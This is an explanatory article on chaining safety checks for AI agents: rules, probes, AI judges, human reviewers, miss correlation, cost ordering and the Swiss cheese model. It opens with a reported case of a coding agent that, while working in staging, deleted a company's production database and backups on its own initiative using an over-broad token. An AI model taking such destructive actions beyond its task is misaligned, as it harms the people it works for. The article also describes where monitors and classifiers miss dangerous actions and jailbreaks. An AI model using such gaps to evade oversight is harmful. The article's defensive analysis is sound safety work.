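# Order and shared failure in layered safety checks for AI agents

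## How checks on an agent's actions are chained

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments. Developers commonly place one or more checks between the model's proposal and the action itself. A check, or layer, is anything that returns a verdict on the agent's input, action or output before the action takes effect. It can be a few lines of code, a small classifier or another language model, and the last check is sometimes a person. Developers use several checks because one may catch a dangerous action that another misses. How much protection this adds depends on how the checks connect and whether they tend to miss the same actions.

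On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes rental-management software. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a problem with credentials. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent then tried to fix the problem itself, using an access token that was intended for a limited function but in practice carried broad permissions. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

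Suppose that a call like this one had to pass four checks before it could run.

### One deletion, four checks

A structural check needs the least computation. It is a fixed rule enforced by code, such as a pattern match, an allowlist or a permission limit. It examines the form of the action, meaning the tool's name, its arguments and its target. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule engine that gives every tool call a risk score between 0 and 1, with a call to a tool named drop_database scoring 0.95. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on which requirements code can settle and which need a model, such a rule runs in microseconds, while an AI judge takes seconds and uses tokens (the units of text by which providers charge).

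A fast check isn't necessarily a good one, though. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, built a rule-based monitor that takes about 7 microseconds per run and withholds the agent's answer when the run looks suspicious. In one comparison it withheld answers on 186 tasks. An unmonitored run of the same model had failed on 100 of those, fewer than the roughly 130 failures expected in a random choice of 186 tasks.

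Rules can't take an action's purpose into account. A command to drop a database can look the same in a test environment, where it is routine, as in production, where it is ruinous. A rule also matches only what someone thought to write down, so one that looks for drop_database misses a deletion sent as an ordinary web request to the cloud provider. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a runtime checker for agent actions, reports 48.1% accuracy for rules on a test set made up mainly of threats that depend on intent, against 83.6% to 85.2% for four AI judges. Permission limits avoid this weakness because they don't depend on recognising a dangerous command. If the PocketOS token had carried only the permissions for its intended function, the call would have failed however it was worded.

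A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations by a learned set of weights, averages the results into a score, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the probes they built at Google DeepMind cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language-model classifiers with comparable accuracy.

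A probe is limited mostly by its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. Their probes are also designed to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks, and nobody at PocketOS was attempting one. To flag the deletion, a probe would presumably need training examples of agents overstepping a task. Running a probe also requires access to the model's internals, and its flags come without reasons. *GateWatch* (2026), which proposes a more readable kind of probe, notes that the dense features used by ordinary probes make their decisions difficult to interpret.

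The third check is an AI judge, a language model that reads a proposed action and returns a verdict on it. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a layered defence against planted instructions, each judge call takes 1.2 seconds on average, while the structural layers together add under 10 milliseconds to a whole run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system.

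A judge can weigh the deletion against what the user asked for, which no rule or probe does directly. But it sees only the text its designers give it, and designers differ on what to include. Lin and colleagues include the agent's recent reasoning so that the judge can follow the whole course of events. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic gives the judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, so that the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision and hostile text in a web page never reaches it. As a result, the judge can't tell whether the agent got an identifier in a command from a real query or made it up. For the PocketOS call, such a judge would see the staging task and the deletion request, and perhaps nothing to show that the target held live data. Anthropic also found that in most of the misses it examined,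 the judge had identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent.

The last check is a person, who can look up facts that none of the other checks received, such as which customers depend on that database. This is by far the slowest check. In the design in Fokou's *Parallax* (2026), the system waits up to 300 seconds for an answer and then refuses by default. The reviewer's attention is scarcer than time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats it as a finite budget: a reviewer who has just approved three hundred harmless requests is likely to approve the next one without reading it, so sending more actions to a person can make the system less safe. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts were probably harmless, but users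 may not carefully read a deletion request that appears among them.

### Two ways to wire them

A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. Nearly everything an agent does is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate can account for most of the interruptions users notice. The joint miss rate of a set of checks is the share of dangerous actions that every check in the set misses.

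These definitions don't cover "review", a verdict many checks can return that hands the action to a person instead of blocking or passing it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran one set of rules and four AI judges over 560 dangerous actions, and one judge returned "review" on 47 of them. That judge's miss rate is 1.4% if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The right way to count reviews depends on whether someone is there to do them.

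In a veto chain, every action faces every check until one blocks it, and any one check can block. The deletion goes through only if the rule, the probe, the judge and the person all miss it, so the chain's miss rate is the joint miss rate of its members. It can never exceed the miss rate of the best check in the chain. False alarms behave the other way round, because a single mistaken flag is enough to stop a harmless action. If the checks' false alarms are unrelated, and f1, f2 and so on are their rates, the chain's rate is

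1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)(1 − f3)…

Four checks that each stop 2% of harmless actions would together stop 7.8% if their false alarms were independent. When false alarms overlap, the total is lower, though never below the rate of the worst single check. Calculating the combined rate this way does not replace measuring it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards around a chat model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. The safeguards' individually measured rates implied that the stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

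An escalation cascade swaps the two effects. Each later check receives only the actions that the previous one flagged, and the rest are cleared, so an action is stopped only if every check flags it. A harmless action is therefore stopped only after several false alarms, and designers can set the first check to flag actions more readily. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of this type that Anthropic built to screen conversations for dangerous weapons content. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on from the first stage to the second. The final system, which uses a probe as its first stage, refused only 0.05% of production traffic.

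Chaining checks in a cascade can reduce false alarms, but it can also let more dangerous actions through. Later checks never see the actions that the first check clears, and they can clear actions that it rightly flagged. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show this trade-off. A fast first stage, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking", flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. A slower second stage, which reasons before it answers, then reviewed the flagged actions and brought false alarms down to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages in sequence missed 17%. The second stage released about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first had caught. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, but adding a stage to a cascade can only raise its miss rate or leave it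 unchanged.

Order mostly doesn't explain such differences. Reordering a veto chain leaves its miss rate unchanged, because an action gets through only if both check A and check B miss it, whichever runs first. The false alarm rate stays the same for similar reasons. Order does affect the amount of computation, since later checks don't need to run once an action is blocked, which is why Lin and colleagues put a privilege check ahead of their judge. The argument assumes that no check alters what the next one reads, as a filter does when it rewrites a prompt. Even a pure cascade gives the same verdicts in either order, provided each check keeps its own threshold.

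The order of checks starts to affect safety when an early check can give final approval as well as block a call. Suppose a rule approves any call that carries a valid token, and a judge would have blocked the PocketOS deletion. If the rule runs first, the database is deleted before the judge receives the call, whereas a judge that runs first and can block outright would prevent the deletion.

Real pipelines contain many checks like that rule, because they mix the two wirings. In the SafeHarness design, the rule engine approves an action if its risk score falls below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score reaches an upper one, and sends everything in between to the judge. Kramár and colleagues use the same two-threshold scheme with a probe in front of a language model. *Agent-Sentry* has a first layer that returns allow, block or ambiguous, and a second that checks values against an allowlist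 and can clear an action but not block it. A judge handles what remains, which was 3.1% of decisions in the main configuration. Fokou's pipeline nests one wiring inside the other. Fixed policy rules first allow an action, deny it or pass it on. A pattern matcher and a small classifier then run side by side, and either can block the action. An AI judge takes actions that the policy reserves for it or for which the classifier's result is uncertain, and anything still unresolved goes to a person.

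Claude Code is another mixture. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without a judge. Other actions generally go through the two-stage cascade. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user.

For a first check that can clear, block or pass an action on, the miss rate of the pipeline is

a + u × m

where a is the share of dangerous actions that the first check clears outright, u is the share it passes on, and m is the miss rate of the later checks on those. If a rule clears 4% of dangerous actions, passes on 30% and blocks the rest, and the judge behind it misses a tenth of what it receives, the pipeline misses 7%. A perfect judge would bring that down to 4% and no further.

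### When two checks miss the same action

People usually justify a veto chain by multiplying the miss rates of its checks. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, together they should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. This holds only if the second check is no more likely to miss the dangerous actions that the first one missed than to miss the others.

The general formula needs one more number, the miss correlation φ (phi). Score each dangerous action 1 for a check that misses it and 0 for a check that catches it. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros: 0 if the misses are uncorrelated, positive if the checks tend to miss together, negative if they tend to miss different actions. The joint miss rate is the average of the product of the two columns. By the definition of covariance, that average equals the product of the two separate averages plus φ times the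 two standard deviations. A column of ones and zeros with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so for two checks with miss rates p1 and p2,

joint miss rate = p1 p2 + φ √(p1(1−p1) p2(1−p2))

This identity is exact and requires no modelling assumptions. If both miss rates are 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. At φ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 1% + 0.3 × 9% = 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. If the two checks miss exactly the same actions, φ is 1 and the joint miss rate is 10%, so the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

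In an escalation cascade, a dangerous action gets through if either check misses it. If p1 and p2 are the two checks' miss rates over all dangerous actions, the cascade's miss rate is p1 + p2 minus the rate at which both checks miss the same action. Correlation between the checks' misses therefore lowers the cascade's miss rate, whereas it raises the miss rate of a veto chain.

| Two checks that each miss 10% | Miss rate as a veto chain | Miss rate as an escalation cascade |
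|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated misses (φ = 0) | 1% | 19% |
| φ = 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| Identical misses (φ = 1) | 10% | 10% |

A second check is still useful when its misses are moderately correlated with the first's. At φ = 0.3, it misses 37% of what got past the first, instead of the 10% expected from its own miss rate, but it catches the other 63%. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that a second check helps whenever it stops anything the first lets through, and that correlation only shrinks the gain.

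The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, since the checks cannot both miss more actions than the better one misses alone. This ceiling also caps φ. When the miss rates differ, φ cannot reach 1, and for p1 ≤ p2 Yang gives its maximum as

√( p1(1−p2) / (p2(1−p1)) )

If one check misses 5% and another misses 20%, φ can be at most about 0.46. At that value, the weaker check misses every action that the stronger one misses, even though the same φ would look moderate for two checks with equal miss rates. To compare φ across pairs of checks, one therefore has to consider the miss rates too, or divide φ by its maximum, as Yang does.

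Measuring φ requires a large test set. On one the size of Yang's, with 560 dangerous actions, two checks that each miss 10% would share about 6 misses if they were uncorrelated and about 21 at φ = 0.3. With only 50 dangerous actions, the expected counts would be about 0.5 and 2, which are too close to tell apart reliably. The identity also requires both checks to face the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that attacking each safeguard separately and correlating the results breaks this condition, because a different prompt defeats each safeguard. With three or more checks, the pairwise correlations no longer determine the joint miss rate, so evaluators have to count the actions that all the checks missed.

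### Three positions

Much of the disagreement over layered checks is about φ, even where the symbol isn't used. Some researchers, including Fokou, want to stack diverse checks with the cheapest first. Fokou argues that an attack that fools a language model is unlikely to also fool a pattern matcher and a fixed classifier, so mixing mechanisms keeps the correlation low. Sceptics worry that the layers may miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that the security literature recommends stacking throughout but had not measured, for any pair of safeguards, whether the two fail on different inputs. Others would rather rely on fixed rules and separate evidence than on more judgements of the same text. Yang lists several systems that take this approach: CaMeL runs the agent's plan as restricted code with a permission check before each tool call, FIDES tracks which data came from untrusted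 sources, and Progent limits which tools and arguments an agent may use.

These positions overlap, and a single pipeline can combine elements of all of them. Measurement can settle their disagreements, at least in principle. Do rules and AI judges miss different actions, and does that still hold when an attacker knows the checks and adapts to them? How many dangerous actions get through when a check that uses little compute can approve them on its own? Do tests of single layers predict what the full pipeline lets through? Does a human reviewer at the final step catch what the automated checks missed, or mostly approve it?

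## The case for stacking checks with the cheapest first

Companies that run language models for many users have a practical reason to layer their checks, because having a good judge read everything costs too much. Safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous weapons content, added about 23% to the cost of running the chat model. Agents make the problem worse, since a single task can involve dozens of actions and the agent may have to wait for each verdict before taking the next one.

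The usual approach is to arrange checks by rising cost, so that the expensive ones read only what the cheap ones couldn't settle. This saves money, and it also lets a company afford a much stronger judge for suspicious-looking cases. On a fixed budget, a judge that reads a tenth of the traffic can cost ten times as much per action as one that reads all of it. How well this works depends on how the checks are connected, though, and putting the cheapest check first in a veto chain saves surprisingly little.

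### The best order for a veto chain

Take two checks, A and B. Running A on one action costs cA, and A blocks a share bA of the actions it receives, harmless and dangerous together. B has cost cB and block rate bB. If A runs first, every action incurs A's cost and only the unblocked ones incur B's, so the average cost per action is

cA + (1 − bA) cB

With B first, it is cB + (1 − bB) cA. The terms cA and cB appear in both and cancel, which leaves A first as the cheaper order when

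cA / bA < cB / bB

Dividing the cost of running a check by its block rate gives roughly the cost of blocking one action. The check with the lowest ratio should go first.

The same comparison gives the best order for longer chains if the checks' verdicts are independent. Swapping two neighbouring checks doesn't affect the checks before them, and the checks after them still receive whatever both let through. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order therefore makes the whole chain cheaper, and repeated swaps sort it by ratio. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, give this proof and relate the result to a 1956 rule for scheduling jobs on a single machine. They also simulated 500 random chains of 50 filters, and sorting by ratio was the cheapest order every time. Sorting by cost alone was consistently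 worse, but more reliable than putting the filters with the highest block rates first, which sometimes sent the whole population through a very expensive filter.

"Cheapest first" is only an approximation. Suppose a pattern matcher costs 1 unit and blocks 0.1% of actions, while a small classifier costs 20 units and blocks 4%. The classifier has the lower ratio of cost to block rate (500 versus 1,000), so it should run first even though it costs twenty times as much.

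Between rules and AI judges the approximation is nearly always right, because judges take so much longer to run. If a rule takes 10 microseconds and a judge takes one second, and the judge blocks 5% of actions, the rule should go first as long as it blocks at least one action in two million. A human reviewer comes last for the same reason, since even a reviewer who blocked half of all actions would take far more time per block than any automated check.

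### When checks block the same actions

With only two checks, the ordering rule holds even if their verdicts are correlated, because the only block rate in the cost formula is the first check's rate over all traffic. With three or more, correlation matters because the second check receives only the actions the first let through, and it may block a very different share of those than it would of all traffic.

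Database researchers worked out how to order filters on streams of data. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) starts with the filter that blocks the largest share of items per unit of processing time. Each later position goes to the remaining filter that blocks the largest share of the surviving items per unit of time.

In one of their examples, ten filters take equal resources to run. Nine are identical and block the same 51% of items, while the tenth blocks the other 49%. A designer who looks only at overall block rates puts the nine identical filters first, so the items that survive the first filter go through eight more that can't block them before reaching the tenth. Each item passes through 5.41 filters on average. Moving the tenth filter to second place reduces the average to 1.49. Something similar could happen with guardrails if a team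 bought several pattern filters that all drew on the same published list of dangerous commands. Each would have a respectable block rate, but the second would add almost nothing to the first.

Finding the best order for correlated filters is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Babu and colleagues prove that choosing the filters step by step, as their method does, never takes more than four times the processing time of the best order, or 2.35 times with 20 filters. In their experiments, the method usually found the best order. Theorists call the same problem "pipelined set cover", and *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (2020) extends the factor-of-four guarantee to a broader class of scheduling problems. Four checks have only 24 possible orders, so a designer can avoid this difficulty by computing the processing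 time of each.

Getting the data is harder. Once a check blocks an action, the later checks never run on it, so an ordinary log doesn't show whether they would have blocked it too. Babu and colleagues solve this by running the remaining filters on a random sample of the dropped items and recording every verdict. A guardrail team could do the same without executing the blocked actions. The log would then show which checks duplicate each other, but not which dangerous actions all of them missed.

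### Why the order saves little on harmless traffic

In the simulations by Paranjape and colleagues, the filters blocked 30% of items on average. Checks on a working agent block a far smaller share, because almost every action is harmless and should go through.

An action that passes a veto chain has gone through every check, whatever their order. If the chain blocks 2% of actions in total, the other 98% go through all the checks, so no ordering can save more than 2% compared with running every check on every action. In the example of the matcher and the classifier, the better order uses 20.96 units per action and the worse one uses 20.98.

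Reducing delay may therefore be a better goal for a veto chain. If the checks run at the same time, the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes, not the sum of them all. When 2% of actions are blocked, the extra computation is at most 2% of the computation needed to run every check on every action. The checks must still finish before the action takes effect, and a human reviewer should presumably still wait for the automated verdicts.

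### Clearing actions early

For two stages, both wirings have the same cost formula:

cost per action = c1 + f × c2

Here c1 and c2 are the costs of the two stages, and f is the share of actions that the first stage passes on. A veto chain passes on everything the first check didn't block, perhaps 98% of actions, while an escalation cascade passes on only what the first check flagged, perhaps 10%. If the first check costs 1 unit and the second 100, the veto chain costs 99 units per action and the cascade 11. The large saving comes from clearing harmless actions early, but the first stage may also clear some dangerous ones.

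The design became well known through the face detector that Viola and Jones (2001) describe in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. Very few of the many small regions in a photograph contain a face, so the detector quickly discards background regions and uses more computation on the promising ones. It ran at 15 frames per second, with detection rates comparable to the best earlier systems. Kramár and colleagues cite the paper as the foundational work behind their own cascade for Google's Gemini models.

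Each stage of such a detector must keep nearly every face but can let through plenty of background for later stages to remove. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, recommend the approach for data in which one kind of example is very rare, and note that standard learning methods don't usually aim for extremely high detection rates. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and 30% of the other regions, the whole detector keeps 90% of the faces and about six in a million of the other regions. If each stage kept only 95% of the faces, the detector would find 60% of them. Dangerous actions are also rare, so the approach carries over to them, with the important difference that faces in a photograph don't adapt to the detector.

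OpenAI uses a version of this in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers first pick out relevant content and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. The company tunes the classifiers for high recall, so they should miss very little. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the reasoning approach takes too much time and compute to apply easily to all content. It also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the open-weight reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, so the check that uses less compute isn't always less accurate.

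### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most detailed public figures on this kind of cascade come from Anthropic's second generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. The system protects chat models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It checks conversations rather than tool calls, but the costs are calculated the same way.

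Anthropic's older design had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a language model that judges the answer in the context of the prompt. Red-teamers, people Anthropic pays to attack the system, found fewer serious vulnerabilities in the new design, but it cost 50% more to run. Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier.

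The smaller first-stage classifier uses about a third as much compute as the new second-stage classifier. Anthropic set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own test sets, and it sends about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If the second stage uses 100 units of compute per exchange it checks, the first uses about 33 and the second adds an average of 10, for a total of 43 per exchange. The first stage accounts for 33 of those 43 units, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

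Overall, the new system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The cost formula predicts a factor of 100/43, or about 2.3, so the published figures are not quite consistent. By either figure, at least half of the improvement came from a more efficient classifier and better engineering, which Anthropic could have adopted without a cascade.

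The measure of safety was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities red-teamers found per thousand queries. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The last row of the table shows a later version that uses a probe as its first stage.

| System | Compute (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
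|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in about 198,000 queries | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The rates before and after the cascade are almost identical, at 0.00885 and 0.00878 per thousand queries, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the cascade is as robust as the single classifier. But the counts are too small to be strong evidence. Two finds in 226,000 queries are compatible with a true rate between about 0.001 and 0.03 per thousand, so the cascade could be several times better or worse than the system it replaced.

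The other evidence is mixed. Finding a high-risk vulnerability in the cascade took 33 hours on average, less than for the exchange classifier. But Anthropic had since changed its bounty programme to give red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria, which improved their submissions. None of their attacks on the cascade got answers to all eight questions that were comparable in detail to an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the target questions, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

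### A probe as the first stage

The first stage accounts for 77% of the cost, so making the second stage cheaper or calling it less often no longer helps much. Even if the first classifier sent nothing to the second, the cascade would cost a third as much as running the second stage on everything. A much larger saving requires a much cheaper first stage.

Probes suit the first check because they need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

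In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, compared with 43% for the two-classifier cascade. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, close to the roughly eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. The single exchange classifier uses over 40 times as much compute as the final system.

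The version with the probe had a refusal rate of 0.05% in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for the first generation, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The two-classifier cascade refused 0.036%, slightly less than the version with the probe, so the probe's advantage is mainly that it uses less compute.

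Some evidence also suggests that a probe and a separate classifier detect different things. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the probe and two separate classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though Anthropic had trained all three on similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped clearly more attacks than either alone, while averaging the two classifiers' scores brought only a modest gain.

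This supports the idea that mixing mechanisms helps more than adding another model of the same kind. But the attacks were fixed in advance and the comparison used scores on weapons-related conversations, so it doesn't establish whether the miss rates of checks on agent actions multiply. Anthropic used the finding in its final system. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system decides using a weighted sum of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, so the second stage can still clear the exchange.

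### Other measurements of cheap first stages

Anthropic had tried the combination a year earlier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons while using little compute. One method was a probe that keeps a running average of its scores over the text, so that a short dangerous passage isn't missed in a long prompt. Another was to retrain only the last layer of the chat model and reuse everything below it. Because the true figures are confidential, they assumed for illustration that the probe uses 0.1% of the full model's compute and the retrained layer uses 4.25%.

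As first stages in front of a full-sized classifier, both cut total compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. By the formula, a first stage that uses 0.1% of the full classifier's compute achieves this reduction if fewer than 9.9% of harmless prompts go on to the second stage. For a first stage that uses 4.25%, the limit is 5.75%. The probe was the better choice when total compute was below 5% of the full model's.

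At some levels of compute, the two stages together performed slightly better than the strong classifier alone, even though the first stage only reduces the number of prompts the strong classifier sees. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happens because the two models make uncorrelated errors. At a low threshold, the first stage clears many harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged by mistake, and very few dangerous ones. They warn that the gain may not survive an attacker who looks for prompts that reliably get past the weaker model. The study can't establish whether it would, because its test attacks came from people who were targeting other classifiers and had no access to these.

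Kramár and colleagues found a similar effect with their two-threshold cascade for detecting cyberattack requests. When the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash did better than running Flash on every case. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the second stage made the results worse. Flash also worked better as the second stage than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

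Kramár and colleagues report wide error bars, which overlap for most of the settings they compared. Their measure of error also gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare and they wanted to avoid bothering ordinary users. A lower error by this measure mostly reflects how well a system leaves harmless requests alone, and a company guarding an agent with access to a production database might choose different weights. Still, the findings informed Google's deployment of such probes in Gemini, so the case for first stages that use little compute rests on more than laboratory tests.

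### Cheap checks first in an agent pipeline

Two-stage checks on agent actions seem to allow similar savings. Claude Code's first stage sends 8.5% of harmless actions to the second stage, close to the 10% in Anthropic's chat cascade. If the first stage uses one unit of compute per action and the second uses ten, the pair averages 1.85 units per action, compared with 10 for running the second stage on every action.

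Some builders want cheap checks without letting those checks relax the safeguards on sensitive actions. Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe an open-source runtime for agents with a pipeline of six layers, arranged from cheap to expensive. The first layer assigns each action to one of ten domains, such as financial actions, code changes or changes to records. The operator has set a level of oversight for each domain: the agent may proceed freely, proceed with a log entry, wait for a person's approval, or not proceed at all. This level is a floor. Later layers match the action against fixed rules, compare it with known bad examples, and look up whether a supervisor has approved it. The final verdict is

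final = max(autonomy floor, safety result)

where a higher value means stricter oversight. Later checks can raise the level above the floor but never lower it. If the operator requires approval for code changes in production, a deployment goes to a person even when every later layer passes it. The PocketOS deletion would have waited for approval too, provided that the first layer recognised the call as a change to records and the operator had put that domain under approval.

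The floor uses almost no computation, but it shifts some of the work to the human reviewer. An operator who sets many domains to "wait for approval" gets strong protection in theory, but also a long queue of harmless requests. Setting them to "proceed freely" removes the queue but leaves protection in those domains entirely to the later layers.

The language-model judge is the last layer, and a strictness setting determines which actions it checks. At the strict setting, it can examine actions that all the cheaper layers passed, as in a veto chain. At the medium setting, it runs only when every earlier layer returns something other than a pass. This keeps the cost low, but the judge then can't catch an action that the cheaper layers let through. Three warnings within five turns automatically switch the session to strict, so an agent that keeps probing the limits gets more scrutiny from the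 expensive judge.

Lupascu and Lupascu add a separate scanner for hostile text, which also runs its checks from least to most demanding: about 200 text patterns, then simple statistics, then trained classifiers that take around 100 milliseconds, then further tools. It stops early only if it detects a threat with high confidence. Clean text goes through every active tier, so the ordering saves little here, as in any veto chain. Stored verdicts probably save more. When the agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments, the system is designed to return the earlier verdict in under 5 milliseconds, although a command that was safe an hour ago may not be safe now.

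ElephantBroker shows how to build such a pipeline but doesn't yet show that one works. Its more than 2,200 software tests check that the components behave as designed. Lupascu and Lupascu don't report how many dangerous actions the layers stop, how many harmless ones they hold up, or how much computation the order of the checks saves.

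## The Swiss cheese model and its critics

People who recommend stacking checks often picture them as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The picture comes from James Reason, a University of Manchester psychologist who studied industrial disasters, and it was meant to explain how organisations come to have accidents. Reason did not use it to multiply the failure rates of barriers, and some of what Reason wrote counts against doing so.

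### What Reason proposed

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) examined disasters such as the Chernobyl explosion, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Each resulted from several failures, none of which would have caused it alone. Active failures are errors and rule violations by the people operating a system. Latent failures are earlier decisions by designers, managers or maintenance staff that may do no harm until something else goes wrong. An industry analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants identified 387 root causes, of which operators had initiated only about 8% by Reason's count.

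According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the drawing began in a pub in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason put in the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, later suggested the cheese metaphor. Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, contains two versions of the drawing, and Hopkins reproduces both in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). The simpler one shows only the slices, while the fuller one has a triangle beneath the barriers that traces their failures back to unsafe acts, workplace conditions and the organisation's decisions.

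Most critics have targeted a still simpler drawing in Reason's *Human error* (2000), an article for doctors. The accompanying text adds that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. Active failures open them briefly, while latent conditions (Reason's later name for latent failures) can leave them open for years.

In these terms, the PocketOS agent's deletion call was an active failure. Two latent conditions were in place before the agent started work: the token's overly broad permissions and the arrangement that let one call delete the backups along with the database. Reason advised looking for such conditions in advance, because nobody can foresee every error that might combine with them. He also warned in the 1990 paper that "still more 'engineering fixes'" can't solve the problems that remain in well-defended systems.

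### How the slices became filters

Defence in depth, or relying on several lines of defence, started in military strategy and spread to reactors, chemical plants, surgery and cybersecurity. Writers on AI safety adopted it too, often with the Swiss cheese picture. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, proposed a multilayered approach. Some lists of layers for AI companies are as broad as Reason's, and include background checks on staff and policies for whistleblowers. A pipeline of runtime checks includes only the layers nearest the agent's action. It leaves out the decisions that shaped those checks, including who granted the agent its permissions.

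Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is also a later addition to the model. Reason wrote in 1990 that an isolated unsafe act has a "vanishingly small" chance of getting through every layer of a highly protected system, but gave no calculation. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) describes the holes as opening and shutting "according to local circumstances". *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005), which summarised the model for a medical audience, describes them as opening and closing at random. That small change makes multiplying seem natural, although local circumstances, such as a rushed schedule, can open holes in several slices at once.

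Reason named safety culture, an organisation's shared values and habits around safety, as one such common cause. It reaches every part of the organisation, so it can weaken every slice. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore, but something else always seemed more urgent. A company that knows its AI judge misses a certain type of action but doesn't fix it has a similar problem, which adding a probe wouldn't solve.

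### Disagreement about what a hole is

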